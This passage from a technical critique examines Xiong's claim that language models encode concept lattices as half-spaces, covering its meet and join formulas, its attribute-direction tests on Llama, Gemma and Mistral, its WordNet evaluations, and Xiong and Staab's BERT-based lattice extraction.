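These formulas are reversed if a profile stands for a concept's attributes, as Xiong says it does. The sparrow's profile on "flies", "has feathers" and "swims" is (1, 1, −1), and the penguin's is (−1, 1, 1). Their minimum, (−1, 1, −1), keeps only the shared attribute, "has feathers", and is the intent of the join. Their maximum, (1, 1, 1), has all three attributes and is the intent of the meet. Definition 7 combines the attribute sets for the meet and Proposition 3 intersects them for the join, so the meet should be the maximum and the join the minimum.

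Xiong's inclusion score gives the same result. A join should be above the sparrow concept, so the sparrow should score higher for inclusion in the join than the join does for inclusion in the sparrow. For a meet, the order of the two scores should be reversed.

| | profile | sparrow in it | it in sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum (printed as the meet) | (−1, 1, −1) | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| maximum (printed as the join) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.73 |

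By symmetry, the penguin gives the same scores, so the minimum is above both birds and the maximum is below both. Rescaling the profiles to unit length changes the scores to 0.58 and 0.47 for the minimum and to 0.55 and 0.64 for the maximum, but not their order. Part of this holds for any pair of concepts A and B. The score for "A in B" increases with every entry of A's profile, so before rescaling, the maximum scores at least as high as A and B for inclusion in any concept. The most specific concepts should fall under everything in this way.

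If the entries of a profile stood for objects instead of attributes, the printed formula for the meet would be right, and the one for the join would sometimes be right. Suppose each entry records whether an animal belongs to the concept, in the order sparrow, penguin, bat, trout. The sparrow concept is then (1, 0, 0, 0) and the penguin concept is (0, 1, 0, 0). Their minimum contains no animals, as their meet should, and their maximum, (1, 1, 0, 0), is the extent of "has feathers", which is their join. But the maximum is only the union of the extents, which may need closing to give the join. For "has feathers" and "swims", the maximum is (1, 1, 0, 1), while the join also includes the bat.

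But reading profiles as lists of members makes the inclusion score wrong. The score checks whether A has the entries that are high for B, which is the right test for attributes, since a sparrow must have whatever defines a bird. For lists of members, the test should check whether B has the entries that are high for A, because every sparrow is a bird but not every bird is a sparrow. No single reading of the profiles makes both the inclusion score and the printed formulas for meet and join correct.

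The version that Xiong published in the ICLR proceedings has the same definition, formulas and appendix, and states that the code will be available in the supplementary materials. Some of the sample results suggest that the experiments may have swapped the two operators printed in the paper. For "dog" and "wolf", the list of joins begins with "predator", "animal" and "canine", and the list of meets begins with "dog", "hound" and "puppy". One would expect the minimum to put general terms first among the joins, but this order doesn't prove that the code used the minimum, because the ranking also depends on how the code scaled the profiles and which candidate words it considered.

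Swapping the formulas would still leave a problem with negative entries, because a profile has a number for every attribute, including those that a list of crosses would leave open. The intent of "has feathers" does not include flying, which means only that its members need not fly. The profile (−1, 1, −1) fits this description, but it is also the profile of an emu, which does not fly. Most birds fly, so the average projections of a real concept such as "bird" would probably be positive on "flies", and "bird" may match the computed join less well than "emu" does.

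### Steering towards a meet or a join

Xiong suggests using these operations for steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its hidden states. Steering would move a vector towards the meet of two attributes to enforce both, or towards a join to make the output more abstract. In the example, adding (0, 0, 2) to the sparrow's vector moves it to (1, 1, 1), which is also in the half-space for swimming. When the directions are independent, there is always a vector that changes one projection and leaves the others unchanged.

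The join does not provide a target in the same way. The sparrow is already inside "has feathers" and every other region above it, so there is nowhere to move it. Steering towards an abstraction would have to weaken the attributes that the concepts do not share. For example, it could move the sparrow to (0, 1, 0), where the soft incidence for "flies" and "swims" is one half. This may be a sensible way to remove detail, but it depends on where a point lies inside the region, which the lattice operations ignore.

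He also proposes negating an attribute by crossing its boundary. A concept lattice can negate an attribute such as "flies" only if the table has a separate column for "does not fly". If the direction of "flies" is d, the direction of this column is −d. Because d and −d are linearly dependent, the exact result for joins no longer applies to every pair of concepts.

### Where the order among attributes comes from

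Farkas' lemma also shows when the directions alone establish a rule such as "everything that flies and hunts is fast". This rule means that R({flies, hunts}) lies inside the half-space of "is fast". In general, R(Y) lies inside the half-space of an attribute b exactly when b's direction is a non-negative combination of the directions in Y. If the directions are independent, none of them is a combination of the others, so they imply no rules, and k attributes give 2ᵏ different regions.

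These regions also form a lattice, but the lattice is the same for any k independent directions. It consists of all subsets of the attributes and is distributive, unlike the concept lattice of the four animals.

Rules with a single attribute on each side, such as "feathers imply eggs", are even harder to express with boundaries through the origin. A half-space whose boundary passes through the origin lies inside another such half-space only if the two are identical, so "has feathers" could imply "lays eggs" only if "lays eggs" also implied "has feathers". Nonzero thresholds allow one-way rules. Suppose "eats grasses" and "eats plants" have the same direction d but require v·d ≥ 2 and v·d ≥ 1 respectively. Every v that meets the first condition also meets the second, but not the reverse. The two boundaries are parallel, so no single shift can make both pass through the origin.

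Xiong plots the directions of the 20 most frequent animal attributes and finds "eat grasses" close to "eat plants". This suggests that the two are related, but the angle between them is the same whichever one you start from, so it can't show that grass-eaters eat plants while many plant-eaters do not eat grass. If points were spread evenly around the origin and the two directions were 30° apart, five-sixths of the points with either attribute would also have the other.

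The rest of the order has to come from where the objects lie. In three dimensions the animal example has eight regions but only seven formal concepts. R({flies, swims}) and R({flies, has feathers, swims}) are different regions, but neither contains any of the four animals, so both correspond to the bottom concept.

In the two-dimensional version in the previous section, by contrast, "flies" and "swims" had opposite directions and positive thresholds, so their half-spaces did not overlap. Both lists therefore had the same empty region, and the eight subsets of attributes gave only seven regions, one for each formal concept. The boundaries did contain the rule that nothing both flies and swims, so no point in the plane could represent a duck or a flying fish.

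To see how a rule can hold without any support from the directions, add a fourth attribute, "lays eggs", with a fourth independent direction. The sparrow, penguin and trout lay eggs, and the bat does not. Every feathered animal in the table now lays eggs, and so does every swimming one. There are 16 regions but only eight formal concepts:

| Intent | Extent |
|---|---|
| none | all four animals |
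| flies | sparrow, bat |
| lays eggs | sparrow, penguin, trout |
| has feathers, lays eggs | sparrow, penguin |
| swims, lays eggs | penguin, trout |
| flies, has feathers, lays eggs | sparrow |
| has feathers, swims, lays eggs | penguin |
| all four attributes | none |

No intent contains "has feathers" without "lays eggs", although half of the feathered half-space lies outside the half-space for egg-laying. That region is unoccupied, but it is useful to a language model, which may have to represent a fictional feathered animal that gives birth to live young. If the directions encoded the rule that feathered animals lay eggs, no point could represent such an animal.

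None of this refutes the lattice representation hypothesis, because the objects' positions are also part of the embedding. But if the model places every object correctly for each attribute separately, the correct lattice follows without any special relation among the directions.

An empty region is also weak evidence of a rule. Xiong's animal dataset has 7,342 objects and 100 attributes. If the attribute directions are independent, their boundaries divide the space into 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The objects can occupy at most 7,342 of these, so nearly all would be empty even if the attributes were unrelated.

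## What did the tests on Llama, Gemma and Mistral find?

A model yields the right concept lattice only if its vectors for objects lie on the correct side of many boundaries at once. Xiong tested this on three open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Linear directions recovered attributes fairly well in all three. The results for is-a relations were weaker and more uneven, and the test of meets has flaws that make its scores hard to interpret.

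### Five tables written by GPT-4o

The data come from five parts of WordNet. In each part, Xiong collected all concepts that fall under the domain's top concept.

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 7,342 | 100 | 7,473 |
| plants | 7,704 | 145 | 8,051 |
| food | 2,506 | 184 | 2,628 |
| events | 1,009 | 60 | 1,079 |
| cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 3,003 |

Xiong used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to supply the attributes that WordNet lacks. GPT-4o first listed yes-or-no attributes useful for classifying things within a domain, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs" for animals. Xiong then gave it a few worked examples and had it mark which attributes each object has. The five tables have about 2.7 million cells altogether. Xiong treats every cell as correct, and the paper reports no check by human annotators.

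The attribute test therefore measures how closely other language models agree with GPT-4o, which can differ from how accurate they are about animals or plants. Models that learned from similar text may share mistakes. WordNet includes many obscure species, and GPT-4o may label an obscure bird as able to fly only because most birds can. A direction that only separated birds from other animals would get credit for matching that label. Random mistakes by GPT-4o would lower the score of a model that places every object correctly. Attributes from human volunteers or a zoological database would help to tell these cases apart.

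General concepts cause another difficulty because "bird", for example, is both an object in the table, with its own row of crosses, and a concept that sparrows and penguins fall under. In formal concept analysis, "bird" should have only the attributes that all birds share. If GPT-4o gives "bird" a cross for flying but leaves that cell empty for "penguin", its table contradicts WordNet, where a penguin is a bird. Xiong uses the table as the standard for attributes and WordNet for the order of concepts, but doesn't report how well the two agree. One could measure this by predicting is-a relations from GPT-4o's crosses alone. The result would be a rough upper limit on how well a model could do by matching the table.

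### Fitting a direction to each attribute

Xiong averages the hidden states over the tokens of each name, and the input seems to be the name without a surrounding sentence. In models that process text from left to right, the hidden state at "German" in "German shepherd" cannot contain any information about "shepherd", but it still counts towards the average.

Names can also reveal the category. Two of the four names WordNet gives for this breed, "German shepherd dog" and "German police dog", contain the word "dog". An attribute direction could detect that word and do well on typical dog attributes without using any information about the breed.

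To find the direction for an attribute, Xiong divides the objects into those that have it and those that lack it. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean vectors of the two groups and Σ₊ and Σ₋ their covariance matrices, which describe how widely each group spreads in every direction. The attribute direction is

d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋).

This is a regularised form of Fisher's linear discriminant. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which the objects vary a lot for other reasons. Covariance estimates are unreliable when there are thousands of dimensions and a group may have only a few hundred members. Xiong therefore uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards an equal spread in all directions, and adds λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix.

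To see the effect of the inverse matrix in two dimensions, suppose the group means differ by (2, 1) and the coordinates are uncorrelated within each group, with variances 16 and 1. Ignoring λ, the formula gives (2/32, 1/2), which points in the same direction as (1, 8).

- Along (1, 8), the means are 10 apart and the standard deviation is √(16 + 64) ≈ 8.9, so the gap is 1.12 standard deviations.
- Along the straight line between the means, (2, 1), they are 5 apart and the standard deviation is √(64 + 1) ≈ 8.1, so the gap is only 0.62 standard deviations.

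If both groups follow bell curves and the threshold is halfway between the means, the discriminant direction classifies 71% of objects correctly, compared with 62% for the straight line.

Xiong places the threshold halfway between the groups' mean projections. The paper states that this minimises errors if the groups are linearly separable and both kinds of error count equally, but these conditions are not sufficient. If three objects with an attribute project to 1, 1 and 10 and three without it all project to −1, a threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. The midpoint of the two means is 1.5, which puts two of the three objects with the attribute on the wrong side. The rule works well when the groups have similar sizes and similar, symmetric spreads.

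### How well the directions recovered the attributes

The next table gives the average F1 scores in percent. "Linear" is the discriminant method. The paper describes the "mean" baseline only as based on centroids, so it probably uses the straight line between the two group means. A random baseline scored between 45 and 50 in all cases.

| | animals | plants | food | events | cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
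| Llama, mean | 63.7 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
| Llama, linear | 82.5 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemma, mean | 50.1 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemma, linear | 83.2 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| Mistral, mean | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Mistral, linear | 81.8 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 |

The linear method scored higher than the mean baseline in all 15 comparisons, by between 7 and 33 points. The gaps are largest for Gemma, where the mean baseline is only 4 to 6 points above random, although the linear scores are as good as Llama's. The attributes are not obvious from the groups' average positions, but they become readable once the method corrects for the spread. Perhaps a few coordinates with a very wide spread dominate Gemma's hidden states, as the first coordinate does in the example above.

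These F1 scores probably average the result for crosses with the result for empty cells, which is called macro-averaging. The random baseline has a precision of about 50% in every domain, as any random method would under macro-averaging. If the scores covered crosses alone, the baseline's precision would equal the share of cells that contain a cross, and it would be a strange coincidence if that share were one half in all five domains. Xiong's chart of model sizes also has an axis labelled "Macro-F1".

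This changes what a score of 82% means. Suppose each attribute applies to 200 of 1,000 objects. A coin toss would then have an F1 of 29% for crosses and 62% for empty cells, an average of 45%, which is what the random baseline scored on animals. Now suppose a direction correctly marks 154 of the 200 objects that have the attribute and wrongly marks 72 of the 800 that lack it:

| | precision | recall | F1 |
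|---|---|---|---|
| crosses | 68.1 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
| empty cells | 94.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| average | 81.1 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama on animals, as reported | 81.4 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

The match is close. This is only a reconstruction, because real attributes vary in how common they are, but it suggests that nearly a third of the predicted crosses for animals may be wrong. Errors at that rate would greatly change an exact concept lattice.

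The scores are also informative only if they come from objects that weren't used to compute the directions, because with thousands of dimensions a direction can fit even arbitrary labels on the objects used to compute it. Xiong mentions a training set and refers to the description of the experimental setup for details, but that description doesn't explain how he divided the objects. The scores suggest that he held some back. The events domain has only 1,009 objects, fewer than the number of dimensions, so a discriminant with little regularisation would have scored close to 100% on its own training objects. The reported scores are lower, though strong regularisation could also explain that. The code for the experiments should show which objects were scored.

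Even a proper split between training and test sets would allow shortcuts if it assigned objects at random. If beagles and bloodhounds are in the training set, a direction that detects hounds is enough to classify a basset in the test set. A harder test would hold out whole branches, for example by fitting "can fly" on insects and mammals and testing it on birds.

Xiong suggests that animals, plants and food score higher than events and cognition because language models encode perceptible attributes, such as shape and movement, more directly. The amount of data may also affect the scores. The two domains with the highest scores have over 7,000 objects each, and the one with the lowest has about 1,000. Food and cognition have similar numbers of objects, which makes them a fairer comparison, and food scores only 4 to 5 points higher.

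### Similar directions can come from similar labels

In Xiong's plot of the 20 most frequent animal attributes, "swim in the water" and "live in sea" are close together, while "lays eggs" is far from "live in water". He concludes that the directions form meaningful groups.

Some of this grouping would appear with any vectors. The difference between the group means, μ₊ − μ₋, is a weighted sum of the object vectors. The n₊ objects with the attribute each have weight 1/n₊, and the n₋ objects without it each have weight −1/n₋. Two attributes with the same crosses therefore have the same weights and the same direction, even if the object vectors are random. For independent random vectors in a space with many dimensions, the cosine between two such differences roughly equals the correlation between the two columns of crosses.

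Most animals that live in the sea also swim, so the directions for these two attributes would be similar in any case. To learn something about the model from these angles, one would have to compare them with the correlations in GPT-4o's table.

### Recovering is-a relations

The second test uses the inclusion score, which compares the projection profiles of two concepts. If the score for "A in B" is high enough, the method predicts that A falls under B. These are the F1 scores against WordNet:

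| | animals | plants | food | events | cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | 47.3 | 47.6 | 33.3 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Llama, mean | 66.7 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Llama, linear | 77.1 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemma, random | 50.6 | 49.5 | 39.1 | 49.9 | 49.5 |
| Gemma, mean | 63.4 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| Gemma, linear | 75.1 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Mistral, random | 49.3 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
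| Mistral, mean | 64.9 | 60.5 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 52.6 |
| Mistral, linear | 72.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The linear method outperformed both baselines in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was Mistral on plants, where it scored 57.1 and the mean baseline scored 60.5. Xiong nevertheless writes that the method "consistently outperforms" both baselines in all domains.

Judging by the random baseline for food, the exception may have more to do with the cut-off than with the vectors. That baseline has a precision of 25.0%, a recall of 50.0% and an F1 of 33.3% for both Llama and Mistral. A method that gave the same answer for every pair would get exactly these scores if half the pairs were true is-a pairs and the scores were averaged over the two possible answers. The answer it always gave would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, and the other answer would score zero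 on all three.

Mistral's linear result on plants must also be an average, because its F1 of 57.1 is lower than both its precision of 65.7 and its recall of 60.6, and an ordinary F1 always lies between the two. If half of the plant pairs were true as well, all three numbers fit a method that is right on about 89% of one kind of pair and only 32% of the other. Such a method would give the same answer for nearly four in five pairs. The average recall would then equal the share of correct answers, which would be nearly the same for the linear method (60.6%) and the mean baseline (60.0%).

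Mistral's other results also suggest that the score depends on something besides the attributes. Its F1 for attributes is within two points of Llama's in every domain, but it is 5 to 13 points behind on is-a relations. If the order of concepts depended only on which objects have which attributes, the two models should be about equally good at is-a relations. The inclusion score also depends on the relative sizes of a concept's projections. Rescaling the profiles to unit length removes overall differences in scale between the models, but a few attributes with large projections could still dominate one model's profiles more than another's.

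The paper also doesn't describe how the false pairs were chosen, which affects what the F1 of 77% means. If most were random combinations such as "sparrow" and "trout", a method could do well just by measuring similarity, because "sparrow" is closer to "bird" than to "trout". Reversed pairs, such as "bird" in "sparrow", would test whether the method can tell the narrower concept from the wider one, and siblings, such as "sparrow" in "robin", would test whether it can distinguish inclusion from similarity. The same score would be far more impressive on reversed pairs and siblings than on random combinations.

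Xiong describes this test as inferring subsumption from the geometry "without access to ground-truth hierarchies". The method doesn't use WordNet's is-a links, but it does use attribute directions fitted to labels that GPT-4o wrote to classify the same objects. If GPT-4o marked every bird as having feathers, having a beak and laying eggs, its labels already contain much of the hierarchy. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o's labels and a model's hidden states together predict is-a relations better than chance, but not how much the hidden states contribute.

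Predicting individual pairs correctly is also much easier than recovering a whole order. On animals, Llama had 75.9% precision and 78.3% recall. If half the test pairs were true, the method wrongly accepted about a quarter of the false ones. The 7,342 animal concepts form about 53.9 million ordered pairs. Even if every concept had 20 superconcepts, only about 147,000 of these pairs would be true. Accepting a quarter of the rest would add more than 13 million false is-a relations, or fewer if the false pairs in the test were harder to reject than typical ones.

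An F1 score also doesn't show whether the predictions form a partial order. A method could accept "A in B" and "B in C" but reject "A in C", or accept both "A in B" and "B in A" for different concepts. Xiong sets out to test whether the recovered table yields "a valid partial order set or concept lattice", but the paper reports no count of such violations. It also doesn't compare the concept lattice of the recovered table with that of GPT-4o's table. The test of is-a relations only covers pairs of concepts, so the statement in *The Hidden Lattice Geometry of LLMs* that the experiments provide evidence of encoded concept lattices goes beyond what was tested.

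### WordNet is nearly a tree

The experiment on meets and joins comes closest to testing the lattice itself. For each domain, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts that share at least one descendant and one ancestor in WordNet. He took the correct meet and join for each pair from WordNet and ranked candidate concepts by how closely their profiles matched the computed meet or join.

This design works only if WordNet contains enough nontrivial meets. A tree with n concepts has n − 1 links, because every concept except the top one has exactly one parent. If the "Hypernyms" column in Xiong's statistics counts is-a links, the animal domain has 7,473 − 7,341 = 132 more links than a tree with the same number of concepts.

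| Domain | Links beyond a tree | As a share of objects |
|---|---|---|
| animals | 132 | 1.8% |
| plants | 348 | 4.5% |
| food | 123 | 4.9% |
| events | 71 | 7.0% |
| cognition | 202 | 7.2% |

In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one contains the other, because the concepts above any descendant form a chain. Their meet is then the narrower concept, and their join is the wider one. For "bird" and "animal", the meet is "bird" and the join is "animal".

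Only the extra links can produce other meets. WordNet places "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", neither of which contains the other, so their meet is "dog", a concept distinct from both. Such pairs are probably rare. If the average animal concept has eight superconcepts, there are about 58,700 comparable pairs. If each of the 132 extra links creates nine incomparable pairs with a shared descendant, there are about 1,200 of those. A random sample of 200 of these pairs would then contain about four that test the meet properly. These assumptions are illustrative, and the count would rise if Xiong excluded pairs whose narrower concept has nothing below it.

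The requirement that sampled pairs share a descendant also spoils the test of joins. Siblings in a tree, such as "dog" and "wolf", can be used to test joins because their join differs from both of them. But they have no shared descendant, so the requirement excludes them. It would have been better to sample pairs for the join without it.

### Are the gold meets correct?

The paper defines the correct, or "gold", meets as the "lowest shared descendants" of a pair, but a meet is the highest shared descendant. For example, "canine" and "domestic animal" share "dog" and everything below it, so their meet is "dog". Their lowest shared descendants are individual breeds, with no reason to prefer one over another. The wording may just be a slip, by analogy with "lowest common ancestor", the correct term for a join in a tree. If the code follows the wording, however, the gold answers are not meets.

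Xiong reports the results as mean reciprocal ranks. The right answer scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, and these scores are averaged over all pairs. He compares his method with a random scorer and with a mean baseline, which averages the vectors of the two concepts and ranks candidates by their similarity to that average. According to the paper, his method beat both baselines for meets and joins in every domain, and its lead was largest for physical things. He shows the results only as bars without printed values, on an axis marked from 0 to 0.6, and doesn't identify the model or models that produced them.

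A random ranking would score about 0.0013 if all 7,342 animal concepts were candidates but 0.18 if there were only 20. The paper doesn't state how many candidates there were.

It is also unclear whether the two input concepts were among the candidates. If most pairs are like "bird" and "animal", the right answer is nearly always one of the inputs. Ranking the two inputs first and second in random order would score 0.75 on such pairs, because the right one would come first half the time and second otherwise. That score is above the highest mark on Xiong's axis. The mean baseline should rank the candidates in almost the same way, since the average of two vectors usually lies close to both, yet it did worse than Xiong's method.

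Perhaps the ranking left out the inputs, or the gold answers had to differ from them. Either would make the answer for "bird" and "animal" wrong or impossible to find. Sampling only incomparable pairs would avoid the problem, but the paper doesn't mention this.

### What the sample meets and joins look like

Xiong also lists the top-ranked terms for six pairs of concepts. For "dog" and "wolf", the meets include "hound", "puppy", "beagle" and "spaniel", which are all dogs but not wolves. In WordNet nothing falls under both "dog" and "wolf", so the correct meet is the empty bottom concept. The pair would not have qualified for the ranking test.

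In all six lists, the first term listed as a meet is the first of the two inputs, and many of the later terms are close relatives of one or both inputs. For "eagle" and "falcon", these include "kestrel", which is a falcon but not an eagle. For "cat" and "lion", they include "leopard". The lists resemble the results of a search for words with similar vectors.

The joins look better, since "predator" and "mammal" both cover dogs and wolves. But the lists also contain words merely associated with the inputs. "Beak" and "nest" appear as joins of "sparrow" and "robin", although neither word is a category that includes sparrows and robins. "Talon" and "sky" appear for "eagle" and "falcon", and "crunchy" for "carrot" and "parsnip".

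Some terms are in both the join and meet lists for the same pair: "feline" for "cat" and "lion", "finch" for "sparrow" and "robin", and "stallion" for "horse" and "zebra". In a lattice, the same concept can be both the join and the meet only if the two inputs are identical. The lists contain related terms ranked by a graded score, so some overlap doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but it suggests that the score measures general relatedness as well as position in the order.

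The experiments don't use the correct meets for this hypothesis. Xiong's theorem concerns the lattice of a table of objects and attributes, so the meets should come from the lattice of GPT-4o's table rather than from WordNet. That lattice can be computed exactly and would provide many more meets than the few in WordNet, including combinations without a name, such as egg-laying animals that live in the sea and are active at night.

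### Larger models

Xiong repeated the evaluation with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher, with modest gains for animals, plants and food and much larger gains for events and cognition. As with the ranking results, the paper gives a chart without values, and it doesn't state whether the scores are for attributes or for is-a relations.

He interprets this to mean that larger models devote more of their capacity to abstract concepts. This is plausible, since the small models already did well on physical things and had less room to improve there. However, the hidden states also grow with model size, from 4,096 dimensions in the 8-billion-parameter model to 8,192 in the largest one, so each attribute direction has twice as many entries to fit to the same labels. To separate the two explanations, one could reduce the hidden states of all three models to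 the same number of dimensions before fitting the directions. No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments, with larger models or with the original three.

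## Can a concept lattice be read from a model's predictions instead?

The tests on Llama, Gemma and Mistral were for attributes in hidden states, but the table of objects and attributes can also come from the words that a model predicts. For example, if a model predicts "fly" after "The eagle is an animal that can", that fills in the cell for "eagle" and "can fly". Xiong and Staab built concept lattices from such predictions in 2025, a year before Xiong proposed the version with half-spaces.

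### From blanks to crosses

They worked mainly with BERT, a masked language model from Google that uses the text on both sides of a blank. Their starting point is a "concept pattern", a sentence with one blank for an object and another for an attribute, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". They wrote three patterns for each subject and turned them into a lattice in five steps:

1. Fill one blank, for example with "fly", and record the probability that BERT gives each candidate for the other blank.
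2. Repeat this for every pattern, and pool the results for each object and attribute by taking their average or their maximum.
3. Take the logarithm of each pooled probability, and rescale the logarithms so that the lowest in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. Enter a cross wherever the rescaled value exceeds a threshold α.
5. Use formal concept analysis to derive the lattice from the crosses.

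BERT scores its whole vocabulary for a blank at once, so one sentence about flying with the animal left blank covers every animal. With 354 animals, 25 behaviours and three sentence patterns, the method needs 75 sentences instead of the 26,550 needed for a separate sentence per combination. This works only if every candidate for the blank is a single token. Animal names in the dataset are single tokens but behaviours such as "live on land" are not, so BERT has to predict the animal from the behaviour.

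Steps 3 and 4 apply one cut-off to the whole table, which can distort it because a word's probability also reflects how common the word is. At α = 0.5, the cut-off is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest pooled probabilities. If these are 0.00001 and 0.1, the cut-off is 0.001. Suppose that in the sentence about flying, "dog" has a probability of 0.002 and "grebe", a less common word, has 0.0002. Then "dog" gets a cross for flying and "grebe" does not, although grebes can fly. Dividing each probability by the word's probability when both blanks are open would reduce this bias.

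Xiong and Staab also describe a method that needs no list of candidates. It samples an animal while both blanks are empty, samples a behaviour for that animal, and then repeatedly resamples each given the other. Their experiments, however, use fixed lists.

### What the two lemmas assume

Lemma 1 states that text can contain enough information to recover the table. It assumes that a true table exists and that each sentence is generated by independently drawing a pattern and an object-attribute pair marked with a cross in that table. Every sentence is therefore true and mentions exactly one such pair. Under these assumptions, an algorithm that counts how often each object and attribute occur together converges to the true table as the number of sentences grows.

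The printed proof has a gap. It compares the relative frequency of each pair with the pair's entry in the table, but if 100 pairs are equally likely, each frequency tends to 0.01, not 1. Entering a cross for every pair that has occurred at least once closes the gap, since false pairs never occur and every true pair eventually does. The animal table has about 3,570 crosses, and if the corresponding pairs are equally likely, it takes about 31,000 sentences on average for all of them to appear.

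The counting algorithm can make mistakes on real text. "Penguins cannot fly" contains both "penguin" and "fly", so the algorithm would record that penguins fly. The lemma also applies only to counting, not to BERT. To connect it to BERT, Xiong and Staab split BERT's training loss on the idealised text into terms for predicting the object, the attribute and the remaining words. Training therefore rewards a model for learning which objects go with which attributes, but this doesn't prove that BERT learns the table.

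Lemma 2 deals with patterns that carry irrelevant information. For an object g, an attribute m, a pattern b and a hidden factor Z, it states that

I(g; m | b) − I(g; m | Z, b) ≤ 2H(Z | b).

The mutual information I measures how much knowing one word helps predict the other, and the entropy H(Z | b) measures how uncertain Z remains once the pattern b is known. In the pattern "In this text, the ___ can ___", for example, Z is the genre of the text. The text might be a fable, in which foxes talk, or a nature article, in which they don't, so "fox" and "talk" may go together because of the genre. If both genres are equally likely, H is one bit. Changing the opening to "In this nature article" reduces H to zero, and genre can no longer explain any link between the two words.

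The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the left side equals I(g; Z | b) − I(g; Z | m, b), which cannot exceed H(Z | b). The inequality gives only an upper limit on the distortion, so a vague pattern may cause no distortion. Even a precise pattern gives wrong answers if the model has learned wrong facts. The inequality doesn't account for these errors, because the proof treats the model's probabilities as those of the text.

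### Regions, animals and diseases

Xiong and Staab tested the method on three tables. They took the official languages of regions from Wikidata, compiled the animal behaviours by hand, and took the symptoms of diseases from a public dataset.

| | Objects | Attributes | Cells with a cross | Crosses per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regions and languages | 165 | 45 | 2.59% | 1.2 |
| animals and behaviours | 354 | 25 | 40.3% | 10.1 |
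| diseases and symptoms | 122 | 33 | 6.76% | 2.2 |

The last column, derived from the others, indicates how much lattice structure each table has. Most regions have a single official language, so the region lattice is mostly separate languages between a top and a bottom. Only the animal table is likely to have many meets.

The results are best for regions, where BERT-base reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.842 with max pooling and 0.823 with average pooling. Max pooling ranked the right answer first in 75% of cases. A baseline that measured distances between the last-layer hidden states of objects and attributes scored 0.340. A smaller and a larger version of BERT did about as well as BERT-base. This is good evidence that BERT has learned these facts, though many of them are easy. BERT trained on Wikipedia, which often states a country's official language outright, and in pairs such as "Germany"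 and "German", the country's name nearly reveals the answer.

For animals the mean reciprocal rank was only 0.19 to 0.21. Xiong and Staab suggest that BERT saw animal behaviours less often in training, but the score is hard to interpret because they do not specify what they ranked:

- If they ranked the 25 behaviours for each animal, the ten or so right answers compete with one another. A perfect ranking would then score 0.29 and a random one 0.15.
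- If they ranked the behaviours but ignored the other right answers, as researchers often do, a random ranking would score 0.21, the same as BERT.
- If they ranked the 354 animals for each behaviour and ignored the other right answers, a random ranking would score only 0.03.

The second test, concept classification, is to decide whether an object has all the attributes of a given concept. It is scored by F1 and by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The table gives the scores with max pooling, using BERT-base for regions and animals and BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text, for diseases. The "no information" columns, calculated from the share of crosses, show the F1 of accepting everything and the approximate mAP of a random ranking.

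| | F1, predictions | F1, distances | F1, no information | mAP, predictions | mAP, distances | mAP, no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regions | 0.703 | 0.214 | 0.05 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| animals | 0.620 | 0.269 | 0.57 | 0.413 | 0.393 | 0.40 |
| diseases | 0.611 | 0.345 | 0.13 | 0.389 | 0.256 | 0.07 |

These calculations assume that most of the tested concepts consist of a single attribute. Concepts with several attributes apply to fewer objects, which would lower the "no information" scores. If the assumption holds, the predictions work well for regions and moderately well for diseases, but barely beat chance for animals, whose table has the richest lattice. The method may still predict some animal behaviours well, since a plot of the animals' predicted attributes separates flying animals from the rest.

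The choice of pooling can greatly affect the results. With average pooling, the smaller BERT ranked official languages very well (0.838), but its F1 on regions was only 0.249, compared with 0.703 with max pooling. Perhaps its average-pooled probabilities are highest for the right language within each region but are not comparable between regions, and a single cut-off works only if they are.

### A meet without a name

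The region lattice contains a concept that Xiong and Staab label "German and French speaking regions". Its members include Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. It is the meet of the German-speaking and French-speaking regions, and English has no common word for it.

The European Union is also an object in this table, and its concept lies below "German and French speaking regions" because it has both languages and many others. The order depends only on the languages, not on political membership, as Switzerland is not in the EU.

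This is one example from a lattice that the authors show only in part. They do not count how many meets in the recovered lattices agree with those in the correct tables. They argue that BERT learns concepts from descriptions ("the eagle can hunt") and not from definitions ("the eagle is a raptor"). BERT's training text contains both, so the experiments cannot show which kind of sentence it learns from. Training models on texts that contain only one kind could test this.

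### Continuations as meanings

Models such as GPT and Llama predict each token only from the ones before it, so a pattern for them must end with the blank. Liu, Trager and colleagues had already proposed an approach that suits such models and needs neither patterns nor a list of attributes, in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023). They represent a text u by how well every possible continuation t fits it. The score M_u(t) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens of t after u. Since there are infinitely many continuations, they sample 20 from each text, each up to 20 tokens long.

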